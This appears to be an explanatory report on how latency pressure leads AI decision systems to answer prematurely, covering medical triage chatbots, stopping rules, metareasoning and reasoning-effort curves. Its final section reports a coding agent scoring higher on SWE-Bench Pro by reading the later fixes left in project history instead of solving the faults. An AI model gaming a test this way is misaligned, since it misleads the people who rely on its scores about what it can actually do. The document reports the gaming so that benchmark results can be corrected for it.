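# Latency pressure and premature answers in deployed AI decision systems

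## What it means for a system to answer too early

Latency is the time between a request or event and a system's answer or action. AI systems now advise patients, place trades and steer vehicles. In each case, a quick response is usually cheaper and more convenient, while a slower one can draw on more computation, more facts or someone else's judgment. Latency pressure is any incentive or constraint that pushes a system to respond sooner, whether it comes from users, competitors, costs or events. This pressure is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when a system commits itself without enough thought or facts, even though it could have waited.

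In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had members of the public play patients and ask chatbots what to do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

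A chatbot that receives such a message can answer at once, ask a question first, or send the user to a person, such as a nurse on a phone line or an ambulance crew. It might ask how fast the pain came on or whether the neck is stiff. Products already make this choice every day. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) concerns ChatGPT Health, a widely used tool launched in January 2026 whose uses include advising the public on how urgently to seek care.

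The choice between answering and asking first matters more when the chatbot can also act. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a test for health agents that book appointments and request prescriptions, describes two hypothetical agents that receive the same input. One books an appointment immediately and completes every booking step correctly, but never checks how serious the problem is. The other asks questions first, spots a risk from the patient's medication and moves the patient to an urgent video visit. Both would pass a test that checked only the booking steps.

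### Latency and its slow tail

Anthropic's *Glossary* defines latency as the delay between submitting a prompt and receiving the output. This definition doesn't specify when to start and stop timing a decision.

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studies models that supervise automated laboratory experiments and times them in two ways. One clock starts when the request is sent. The other starts when the new measurement becomes available, so it also counts the time spent preparing the request and holding it back. The second clock is the relevant one for a chemical reaction, which continues during that time. Chatbot makers often quote the time until the first piece of text appears. That figure matters to somebody watching a screen, but an order to sell shares has no effect until it is complete. In the headache case, the sensible clock runs from the user's first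 message to the moment the user knows where to go, including the time spent on any questions.

Latency also varies from one request to the next. Typical latency is usually the median. Tail latency is the slow end of the range, which engineers state as a percentile. If the 99th-percentile latency is one second, one request in a hundred takes longer than that. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) shows why these rare delays matter. Suppose a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but has a 99th-percentile latency of one second. A request that needs replies from 100 such servers has to wait for the slowest. The chance that all 100 reply within a second is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so about 63% of requests take longer. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that makes 20 calls one after another. If each call has an independent 1% chance of stalling, about 18% of the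 agent's tasks will have at least one stalled call.

A language model's response time also depends on the length of its output. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a paper on scheduling model requests, points out that this length varies considerably even when the prompt and the configuration are identical. Small slowdowns add up over a long answer, so the average response time can look acceptable while the users with the slowest responses wait far too long.

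When a system has a deadline, its slowest responses can determine the outcome. In the laboratory that Barazandeh and colleagues consider, an answer that arrives late is useless, and the software carries out a default action, a preset response such as rejecting the sample. A model may well be slowest on difficult cases, where its answer would have helped most, so a deadline that loses only a few answers can lose the most valuable ones. Someone who sets the deadline from the median response time will not notice this loss.

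### When an early answer is premature

An answer is premature if the system had time to compute further or gather more information, and the expected improvement in its decision outweighed the harm from the delay.

Many early answers easily pass this test. Dean and Barroso describe Google search systems that occasionally reply before every server has returned its results. Any one server has less than a one in 1,000 chance of holding the best result, so waiting for a slow one delays the reply for almost no benefit.

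A wrong answer is premature only if more time could have improved it. Otherwise it is a plain error, and slowing the system down only delays the same mistake. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) gives programmers a way to tell the difference when an AI coding tool fails. They first check whether the model had the context it needed. If it did, they ask, "did it not try hard enough, or did it not know enough?" A skipped file or an unrun test points to too little work, which more time would have fixed. A model that had the context, clearly tried and still failed has reached the limit of its ability. Even that failure counts as premature if a stronger model or a competent person was available and worth the wait.

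Whether an answer turns out to be right is a poor test of whether it was premature. A chatbot that recommends rest for a severe headache without asking anything may turn out to be right, because most headaches are harmless. Its answer was still premature if one quick question could have ruled out a dangerous cause. A fair judgment depends on what the system could have known when it answered, and how much time or effort finding out would have taken.

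The dark-room reply is hard to classify. The other participant got correct advice after sending nearly the same words, which suggests that the message contained enough information. If so, the reply was either a plain error or a hasty reading that more reasoning would have caught. But Bean and colleagues also report that users' first messages often contained only part of the necessary information, and in those cases the system should ask for the rest. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to run the message many times, with more reasoning in some runs and the missing facts in others, and see which change corrects the advice.

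### What a system can wait for

A system that delays its answer can be waiting for more of its own computation, for outside evidence, or for a person or slower system.

More computation helps when the necessary facts are available but hard to combine, as when two medicines on a list of six interact badly. It cannot supply missing facts. A full minute of reasoning about a headache cannot establish whether the patient's neck is stiff, although it may show that this is worth asking.

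How long a system must wait for outside evidence depends on the source. Some evidence arrives without a request, like the next market price or a fever that rises overnight, but some comes only if the system asks for it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google Research (2025) note that laypeople may not know which details to mention when they want to find the cause of their symptoms, so a chatbot that never asks may never receive them. They built one prototype with instructions to ask between four and ten clarifying questions before answering. A later version showed the best answer so far in a side panel while the questions continued in the main column. This gives the user something during the wait, at the risk that the user acts on the provisional answer and leaves.

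Deferral means passing a decision to a person or a slower system instead of making it. A clinician can examine the patient and has the authority to prescribe, and extra computation gives a chatbot neither ability. But clinicians have queues. In PatientAgentBench, the agent can message the patient's regular doctor or put the patient in line for a virtual visit, and the waits are very different, which matters for somebody with chest pain. A deferred decision has to wait for whoever receives the case, so the system still needs a default action until then.

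### How a language model spends time

A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, writes one token at a time. A token is a word or fragment of a word, and for Claude it averages about 3.5 English characters. The model adds each new token to the text so far and runs the whole computation again to get the next, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model, as Hallie explains. Reading is fast by comparison. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives the rule of thumb that halving the output may cut latency by about half, while halving the prompt may cut it by only 1–5%.

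Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so thinking longer means generating more tokens. According to OpenAI, its models may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A model that generates 100 tokens a second, for example, needs two seconds for a 200-token reply. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the user waits 52 seconds for the complete answer. Inference-time compute is all the computation a trained model uses on one request, including this reasoning.

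Models also spend time on tool calls. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool, such as a web search or a lookup of a patient's medication list, and gives it inputs. The model uses tokens to write the call, the software runs the tool, and the model reads the result and may reason again before the next step. The time goes partly to computation and partly to waiting for outside evidence, and a slow database can take longer than the model.

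Reasoning effort is a product setting that controls how much inference-time compute a model tends to use. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level. OpenAI suggests "none" for voice and simple classification, "low" for work such as customer support, and "xhigh", one step below the top, for jobs like security review where a long run is acceptable. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation explains that on Claude models the setting covers all the tokens in a response, so a lower level also means fewer and terser tool calls. Each model's maker picks its default level.

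The effort level is an input to the model, which has learned in training how thorough and how certain to be at each level before it treats a task as done. The setting therefore adjusts a learned stopping rule, which determines when the model stops thinking or gathering evidence and commits to an answer. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the model will still do some reasoning on a sufficiently hard problem at the lowest level, so the setting is not a reliable way to meet a hard deadline. A cap on tokens is firmer but crude, because it cuts the model off wherever it is. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model produces any visible text, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

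Lower effort reduces some kinds of waiting more than others, so the same setting can produce a useful question in one product and a premature answer in another. Hallie writes that at low effort Claude tends to ask the user for more context instead of spending tokens to work things out. Asking can be a good way to wait. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for fast, high-volume work, is more likely at low effort to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when an agent's instructions are long.

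### Where deadlines come from

Some deadlines come from events that proceed whether or not the system has answered. A car approaches an obstacle, or news moves a share price before the order goes in. Barazandeh and colleagues cite a laboratory reaction that has to stop after 35 seconds. Designers can't extend these deadlines. They can change only the circumstances around them, by making the car drive slower in fog, preparing part of the answer beforehand, or choosing a safer default action.

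Users' patience sets a more flexible deadline. Dean and Barroso note that systems that respond within about 100 milliseconds feel more fluid than slower ones. But people tolerate far longer waits when they can see progress. OpenAI recommends streaming text as the model produces it and, for reasoning models, showing a short opening remark before the deeper reasoning begins. These measures make the wait feel shorter without reducing the model's thinking time. The reason for the wait also matters. People whom Sayres and colleagues interviewed about their own health questions valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

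Deadlines set by competition are human choices, though a single firm may be unable to change them alone. A trading firm that is a millisecond behind its rivals misses the good price, and a chatbot company may fear losing users to a faster product. To these firms, the deadline can seem as fixed as the time a falling object takes to land, but an exchange or a regulator can slow all the traders at once.

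Serving cost is a less obvious pressure to answer early. Customers pay the output rate for reasoning tokens they never see, so longer reasoning means a larger bill. OpenAI's *Cost optimization* says that cost and latency are typically linked, because fewer tokens and smaller models reduce both. But OpenAI also charges less for batch and flex processing, which return results more slowly, so a company that cares about cost and has nobody waiting for an answer may do best with the slowest service.

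Most products face several of these deadlines at once, and the shortest tends to take precedence even when it shouldn't. One way to identify which deadline is in force is to ask what a ten-second delay would change, and for whom. For the student with the headache, ten seconds make no practical difference to a bleed around the brain, while ten hours can be fatal. A limit measured in seconds therefore comes from the product, not the illness. The system has time to ask about the student's neck, but not to conduct a long interview with someone who has already described an emergency.

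The source of the deadline also determines who is responsible for a bad decision. When an event sets the deadline, the system cannot wait past it, and a rough answer in time may be the best one possible. When a company sets the limit to please users, match a rival or save money, it chooses not to allow more time. That choice may be right, but the company has to defend it by what the speed gained and how much worse it made the answers.

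## Working out whether waiting is worth it

A system should wait another unit of time if the value of the information it would gain exceeds the expected loss from that delay. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. "Expected" means averaged over many similar cases, so a designer can estimate both quantities before any particular case arrives. The rule applies to extra computation as well as to gathering outside facts, because a system can also learn something by reasoning for longer.

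### One question before sending a patient in

Suppose a chatbot reads a patient's message and estimates a 10% chance of an emergency. A missed emergency counts as a loss of 100 and a needless emergency visit as a loss of 5, in units that combine harm, money and inconvenience. These numbers are invented, but the method works the same way with real ones.

If the chatbot answers now, telling the patient to stay at home has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100), and sending the patient in has an expected loss of 4.5 (90% of 5). Sending the patient in is better, even though the patient is probably fine.

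The chatbot could ask a question first. Suppose 90% of patients with an emergency would answer yes (the question's sensitivity) and 80% of the others would answer no (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have an emergency and 900 don't. If the chatbot sends in only those who answer yes, it misses 10 emergencies, a loss of 1,000, and sends 180 people on needless visits, a loss of 900. The total is 1,900, or 1.9 per patient. The question lowers the expected loss from 4.5 to 1.9, so it is worth 2.6 per patient.

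Suppose each minute of delay does 2 units of harm in a true emergency and none otherwise. Only one patient in ten has an emergency, so the expected harm is 0.2 per minute. The question reduces expected harm by 2.6, so it is worth asking if it takes less than 13 minutes (2.6 / 0.2). A perfect question, which removed all error, would reduce expected harm by only 4.5, so no question justifies waiting longer than 22.5 minutes. For an illness that did harm 15 times as fast, the original question would have to take less than 52 seconds.

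The result depends heavily on how likely an emergency was to begin with:

| Chance of an emergency | Best action now | Expected loss now | Value of the question | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stay at home | 1.0 | 0 | None |
| 3% | Stay at home | 3.0 | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
| 5% | Go in | 4.75 | 3.3 | 33 minutes |
| 10% | Go in | 4.5 | 2.6 | 13 minutes |
| 20% | Go in | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3 minutes |
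| 30% | Go in | 3.5 | 0 | None |

Staying at home and going in are equally good when the chance of an emergency is about 4.8%, and the question is most valuable near that point. If the chance is 30% before asking, the question is worthless because neither answer would change the chatbot's advice. Even a patient who answers no still has about a 5% chance of an emergency, which is enough to justify going in.

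The calculation also depends on a value judgment. Without the question, the chatbot misses no emergencies but sends 900 people in needlessly. Asking it spares 720 of them the trip but leaves 10 people with an emergency at home. This lowers the average loss only because a missed emergency counts as 20 times as bad as a needless visit. If it counted as more than 72 times as bad, the chatbot should send everybody in, and the question would again be worthless. Whoever sets the response time has to choose this ratio or accept one that somebody else has built in.

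### Gathering evidence until it is strong enough

A chatbot can often ask several questions without deciding in advance how many. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presents a stopping rule for this situation, called the sequential probability ratio test. The test applies when there are two possibilities, such as an emergency or no emergency, and evidence arrives one piece at a time.

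The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence so far would be in an emergency than otherwise. If the pieces of evidence are independent, each new one multiplies the ratio. The system stops and decides "emergency" when the ratio rises to an upper threshold, decides "no emergency" when it falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of misses, the thresholds are approximately:

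- upper threshold: (1 − β) / α
- lower threshold: β / (1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the upper threshold is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and the lower one is 1/19. Suppose each signal favours one side by 3 to 1, as it would if signals were right three times in four. One signal for an emergency gives a ratio of 3, two give 9 and three give 27, which passes 19. Each signal against an emergency cancels one signal for it. So the system stops as soon as one side leads by three signals, whether the count is three to none or five to two.

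This saves time because clear cases end early. The test needs 5.6 of these signals on average and makes the wrong decision in 3.6% of cases, slightly better than the 5% target because 27 exceeds the required 19. A system that always collected the same number of signals and followed the majority would need nine to bring its error rate below 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two possibilities is true. Some cases still take much longer than average, and about one in ten is undecided after nine signals.

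Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) leaves the investigator to choose the test's error rates by deciding which risks of a wrong decision are acceptable. In the triage case, the losses from delay and error can guide that choice. If each signal takes a minute, waiting for a lead of three adds a loss of about 1.1 from delay and leaves an expected loss of about 0.5 from errors. The total of 1.6 is well below the 4.5 from acting at once. But equal error rates are probably not best here, since a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer would require more evidence before telling someone to stay at home than before sending someone in.

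The multiplication also fails if the signals aren't independent. If a model reads the same message three times and gives the same answer each time, those answers aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because any misunderstanding is likely to recur. A system that counts them separately will reach its threshold and stop before the evidence justifies it.

### Declining to decide

Wald's test always ends by choosing one of the two sides. A system that can't collect more evidence may still be able to refuse the case, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for refusing. In pattern recognition, the problem Chow studied, a machine estimates the probability that an input belongs to each category and picks the most probable one. Its chance of error is one minus that probability. If correct answers carry no penalty, the machine should refuse when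 its chance of error exceeds the penalty for a refusal divided by the penalty for an error. For example, if the penalty is 5 for a refusal and 100 for an error, it should refuse whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%.

Chow also showed that a designer can work out the error rate from how the refusal rate changes with the threshold. Suppose the designer raises the threshold from 5% to 6%, and the machine now accepts an extra tenth of all cases. Each of those cases has a 5–6% chance of error, so the overall error rate rises by about half a percentage point. The designer can calculate this without checking any answers, provided the machine's probabilities are accurate.

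The same reasoning works in the triage case, where the two kinds of error carry different losses. Suppose the chatbot can hand the patient over to a nurse who always decides correctly, with a loss of 2 for the nurse's time and the patient's wait. Handing over is then the best immediate choice whenever the chance of an emergency is between 2% and 60%. At 10%, it reduces the expected loss from 4.5 to 2. Asking the chatbot's question first and handing over only the patients who answer yes lowers the expected loss further, to about 1.5 plus the loss from the time the question takes. Real nurses make mistakes too, so a deployed system would also need to estimate when the nurse is likely to do better than the chatbot.

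### Deciding when to stop thinking

Extra computation is useful only if the result arrives in time. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Someone hidden behind a partition places the objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object before it reaches the end, and longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely. Because the intervals vary, the robot has plenty of time for some objects but less for those that arrive together.

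A procedure that always needs ten seconds gives no answer to a robot that has only eight, and makes no use of the extra time if the robot has thirty. Dean and Boddy proposed *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and still return an answer, and whose answers improve predictably with time. A graph of that improvement is called the algorithm's performance profile. A reasoning model that writes its answer only at the end is not an anytime algorithm. Sayres and colleagues built a health chatbot that comes closer, because it shows its best answer so far in a side panel.

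Many performance profiles show diminishing returns, which determine when to stop. Suppose a system's expected loss starts at 8 and halves with every ten seconds of thought, while each ten seconds of delay adds a penalty of 1. The first ten seconds reduce the loss by 4, the next ten by 2, and the third ten by 1, which only equals the added penalty. The system should stop somewhere between 20 and 30 seconds. At 60 seconds its answer is much better, with an expected loss of about 0.1, but the delay penalty has reached 6. Real systems have less regular profiles, so designers have to measure them.

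The profile may also turn downward. Dean and Boddy point out that the observations behind a plan can become obsolete while the robot is still planning. Similarly, if a trading system spends a second analysing a price, the price may change before it finishes.

When several cases compete for one processor, thinking about one of them delays the others. For cases with diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy give each small slice of time to the case whose answer is improving fastest. A hard case shouldn't automatically get the most time, because more thinking may not improve its answer.

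Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies it to an urgent medical decision. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, she may take a long time to come off it and could die of pneumonia. If she needs one and treatment is late, her heart may stop. As in the triage example, delay harms the patient only if she needs the treatment.

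The computer estimates the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts, and a full calculation can take too long. Horvitz and colleagues used a method that starts with a wide range for the probability and gradually narrows it. On their 1980s computer, the range in a typical case halved about every 36 seconds. The doctor only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile, which is 4.8% in the triage case. If the computer finds that the chance of an emergency is between 10% and 35%, it should stop and send the patient in, because narrowing the range further couldn't change the advice. In their trials, the estimate could cross the decision point well before the full calculation was complete.

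Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computing, including the delay. The computer should act once this value is zero or negative for any amount of further computing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory for choosing between individual computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that their 1991 definition of a computation's value is the improvement it brings if the system continues in the best possible way afterwards, minus the penalty for all the computing this involves. The system acts when no computation has a positive value.

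Evidence from games suggests that stopping early helps when the saved time has another use. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) modified a Go program that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations of the game. Their version stopped when another simulation was unlikely to change the move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against the standard version. It also chose its simulations differently, so stopping early accounts for only part of the advantage. The advantage was largest with an intermediate number of simulations per move. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, saving simulations helped little.

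### Acts that cannot be undone

Waiting is worth more when the alternative is irreversible. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry established this for decisions such as whether to build on unspoiled land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument with two periods. The owner of some land can develop it now, which is permanent, or preserve it and decide again later, when they will know how valuable development turned out to be.

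Suppose developing now earns 4 in the first period. In the second period, developed land will be worth either 20 more or 10 less than preserved land, with equal probability, so on average it will be worth 5 more. Developing now therefore has an expected value of 9. An owner who forgets the chance to learn will compare this with preserving now and developing later, which has an expected value of 5, and will develop at once. But an owner who waits will develop only if the news is good. Waiting therefore has an equal chance of yielding 20 or nothing, and its expected value of 10 makes it the better choice.

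The option value is 10 minus 5, or 5, which is what the owner gains from being able to respond to the news. In general, it is the average of the best outcomes minus the best of the average outcomes, and Fisher shows that it can never be negative. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so an owner who cares only about average profit should still wait.

If the owner could restore developed land for a cost of 2, the conclusion would reverse. Developing now would earn 4, followed by either a gain of 20 or a restoration cost of 2, for an expected value of 13. So making an action reversible can be a good substitute for waiting. A software agent that is unsure whether to delete some files can move them to a folder from which the user can recover them. This lets it act immediately and still use whatever it learns later.

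Designers shouldn't count irreversibility twice. Fisher describes option value as the value of information to someone who has kept both choices open, so it shouldn't be added as a separate benefit. The triage calculation already treats the chatbot's advice as final, and its figure of 2.6 includes the benefit of not committing too soon. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis adds that the argument for waiting requires an opportunity to learn. Waiting doesn't make an irreversible act safer if nothing relevant will become known in the meantime.

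A partial commitment, such as buying a tenth of the shares now and the rest later, is harder to analyse than an all-or-nothing choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review earlier work in which the prospect of learning sometimes justified a larger first commitment. They argue that such cases are unusual and probably unimportant in practice, but a designer whose system can make partial commitments should still check whether a smaller first step is better.

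Waiting can have irreversible consequences too. A patient on the way to hospital can usually turn back, but a patient who stays at home with a bleed around the brain may lose the chance of effective treatment. In that case, sending the patient to hospital keeps more options open than waiting does.

### Objections to the rule

In practice, a system usually evaluates one question at a time, and this can make it stop too soon. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 40%. One question with the same accuracy as before doesn't help, because the chatbot would send the patient in whatever the answer. But if there is a second, independent question that is just as accurate, a patient who answers no to both has only about a 1% chance of an emergency and can stay at home. The two questions lower the expected loss from 3 to about 1.5. At a minute each, the delay adds about 0.9 to the loss, since the chatbot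 asks the second question only after a no to the first. Asking is therefore worthwhile, but a system that looks only one step ahead would never ask the first question.

Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) recognises this problem, calling the assumption that each computation is the last "untenable in general". Yet their Othello program used this one-step rule and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the rule favours continuing, continuing is best, so only its decisions to stop may be wrong. Before stopping, a system should therefore also check a few promising combinations of questions. Similarly, *The Value of Sequential Information* argues that a first piece of information is worth more when the buyer can go on to buy others, because it also helps the buyer decide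 whether they are worth the price.

Another objection is that the calculation takes time. Finding the best possible sequence of computations is usually harder than the original problem, and a system that attempted it could miss its deadline while deciding how long to think. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that some metareasoning can do better than either a perfect calculation or none. Horvitz and colleagues suggest doing much of the work in advance. For example, the triage chatbot's designer can establish beforehand that a one-minute question is worth asking when the chance of an emergency is between about 1.1% and 25%. During a conversation, the chatbot then only needs to compare its estimate with those two numbers.

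A more serious objection is that the estimate may be wrong because the model is miscalibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match how often things happen. Suppose the chatbot puts the chance of an emergency at 1% when it is really 10%. Based on its estimate, even a yes would not justify an emergency visit, so it tells the patient to stay at home without asking the question. It calculates an expected loss of 1, but the true expected loss is 10, and asking would have reduced it to 1.9. Overconfidence therefore makes the immediate answer worse and also makes the question that would have corrected it seem not worth asking.

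Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best balance between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper recommends a separate threshold for each category, which helps if a model is overconfident about some categories and underconfident about others. A triage system could set a higher threshold for "stay at home" than its raw probabilities suggest. Designers can also check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. If the estimate is 10%, a one-minute question is still worth asking even if the true figure is 2% or 20%. If the estimate is 1%, a small error changes the decision, so the chatbot shouldn't rely on that estimate.

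Finally, continuing to wait is also a decision. While the triage chatbot asks questions, the patient is usually at home. If it never gives an answer, the result is the same as advising the patient to stay there, with an expected loss of 10 instead of 4.5. The loss from delay should include this, but a designer can easily omit it by treating the time before an answer as neutral. The calculation needs an estimate of the loss when no answer comes, whether the decision concerns a patient, a trade or a vehicle.

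Even a system that follows the best rule can occasionally wait a very long time. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the evidence keeps cancelling out and the system is always right to take one more sample. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, but no fixed number of samples is certain to be enough. However, they prove that the expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the triage case, the corresponding limit is the 22.5 minutes from earlier. If a chatbot waits longer than that on average in such cases, it is overestimating what its next question will reveal. The designer still has to set a final deadline for the rare case that runs on and choose a default action, which in this example should be to send the patient in.

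## Measuring what extra thinking time buys

The best time to stop depends on how fast an answer improves. Nobody can calculate this in advance for a language model, so a designer has to run the model for different lengths of time and check its answers. The resulting curve of accuracy against time, called a performance profile, describes one system on one mix of tasks. A curve for sorting customer complaints is a poor guide to how the same model will do on tax returns.

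### How thinking time became adjustable

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long reasoning before answering. A graph in the announcement showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose as OpenAI allowed more computation per problem. But the computation axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation again.

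A month earlier, Charlie Snell and colleagues had shown in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the way a model uses its computation also matters. A common method generates many answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. They matched this method's accuracy with about a quarter of the computation by choosing an approach to suit each question's difficulty.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long a model reasons, in *s1* (2025). To shorten the reasoning, the software ends it at a set number of tokens and makes the model answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks the model's attempt to finish and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. Lengthening the reasoning this way raised their model's accuracy on AIME problems from 50% to 57%.

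Most users now control thinking time through a reasoning effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that model makers build this setting in different ways. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in the prompt. Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning, much as budget forcing does. The makers of Kimi K3 penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget. The same "high" setting may therefore mean very different waits on different products.

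### Drawing the curve

To draw a curve, a designer needs a sample of tasks in the proportions the product will receive, and a reliable way to score the answers. The model attempts every task at every effort level, with the same prompt and tools. Sun and colleagues did this with eight models on four tests, including AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they had each model attempt each AIME problem ten times and each GPQA question four times. The designer then plots the average score at each level against the typical response time, and records the slowest responses separately.

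Time must be measured with a clock, because effort labels and reasoning token counts can both be misleading, especially when the model works as an agent. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, solved at every effort level. With reasoning switched off, the model averaged 21.5 calls per task, against 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

A designer should group the results by setting rather than by answer length. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) explains that models tend to finish easy problems early and correctly, so the long answers come mostly from hard problems. Suppose a model answers 80 easy questions correctly within ten seconds, then spends a minute on each of 20 hard ones and gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 100% on short answers and 50% on long ones. This gap doesn't show that longer thinking does harm,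 because the model might have got every hard question wrong in ten seconds.

Comparing different models can also obscure the effect of extra thinking time. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, compared ten models and found that those writing more reasoning tended to pass fewer tasks. But raising each model's reasoning effort significantly improved five of the ten, made no clear difference to four and harmed one.

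A few measured points are enough to fit a smooth curve. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models response time as a fixed base plus a constant amount for each reasoning token. Its accuracy curve rises towards a ceiling, with each further token adding less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off quickly, while competition problems needed far more reasoning. Such a curve is useful between the measured points but unreliable beyond the longest reasoning tested, where accuracy may stop rising or start to fall.

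### Finding the best stopping time

Suppose each doubling of thinking time adds 3 percentage points of accuracy, and each second of waiting is as bad as losing 0.1 point. Going from 20 to 40 seconds gains 3 points, which outweighs the 2 points lost to waiting. Going from 40 to 80 seconds gains another 3, but the extra wait is as bad as losing 4. The best time to stop is when accuracy is rising by exactly 0.1 point per second. After *t* seconds, it is rising by 3 / (*t* × ln 2) points per second, where ln 2 is about 0.693, so the best time is about 43 seconds.

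Stopping at 30 or 60 seconds instead of 43 loses only about a quarter of a point, and stopping at 20 or 80 loses only one point. A designer who estimates the penalties roughly right will therefore choose a reasonable time. A tenfold error is more serious. If the penalty were 0.01 point per second, the best stopping time would be more than seven minutes.

The cost of a second's wait depends on who is waiting and what a correct answer is worth. Sun and colleagues value waiting at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, or about 0.9 cents a second. At that wage, if a correct answer is worth about $9 more than a wrong one, each extra second must raise accuracy by about 0.1 percentage point to justify the wait. In their coding tests, waiting often cost more than computation. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest tested effort cost $1.24 per task in fees and $4.62 including the user's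 time. They assumed that the user did nothing else during the wait, so the true cost is lower for someone who can do other things. It is higher for someone who also has to wait for slow tools, which their estimate leaves out.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from an independent firm that tests AI models, provides a real curve. It covers the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The score combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The last column subtracts one point for each minute, as an example:

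| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Seconds until an answer starts | Score minus 1 point per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 39.9 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 45.4 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 96.5 | 45.6 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 200.4 | 37.8 |

High effort is the best choice at this time penalty, and remains best for any penalty between about 0.2 and 2.1 points per minute. Max effort takes more than twice as long as high and scores two points more. Xhigh takes longer than high and gets the same score, though rounding could hide a small gain.

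The default for this model is medium. Moving to high lengthens a task by only about a fifth, but makes the wait for an answer to start six times as long. Medium therefore seems low for somebody who hands over a whole task, but makes more sense in a conversation, where a user notices how soon the reply begins. A developer setting the default has to choose between these users.

Other models have flatter curves. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also since replaced, scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max effort, where it generated 11 times as many tokens. That is a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling of tokens. Going from xhigh to max raised the score by one point and the cost of each task by $1.04.

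### Curves that promise too much

A model given more thinking time can score higher by finding existing answers rather than by reasoning better. SWE-Bench Pro tests coding agents on fixing faults in real software projects, and some copies of those projects contained the later correction in their history. GPT-5.6-sol read that correction on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% of the tasks at both levels. The test had only 44 tasks, so it could have missed a modest benefit from extra effort, but most of the apparent gain had come from finding the answer. A company whose agents will face new faults should expect results closer to those of the restricted test.

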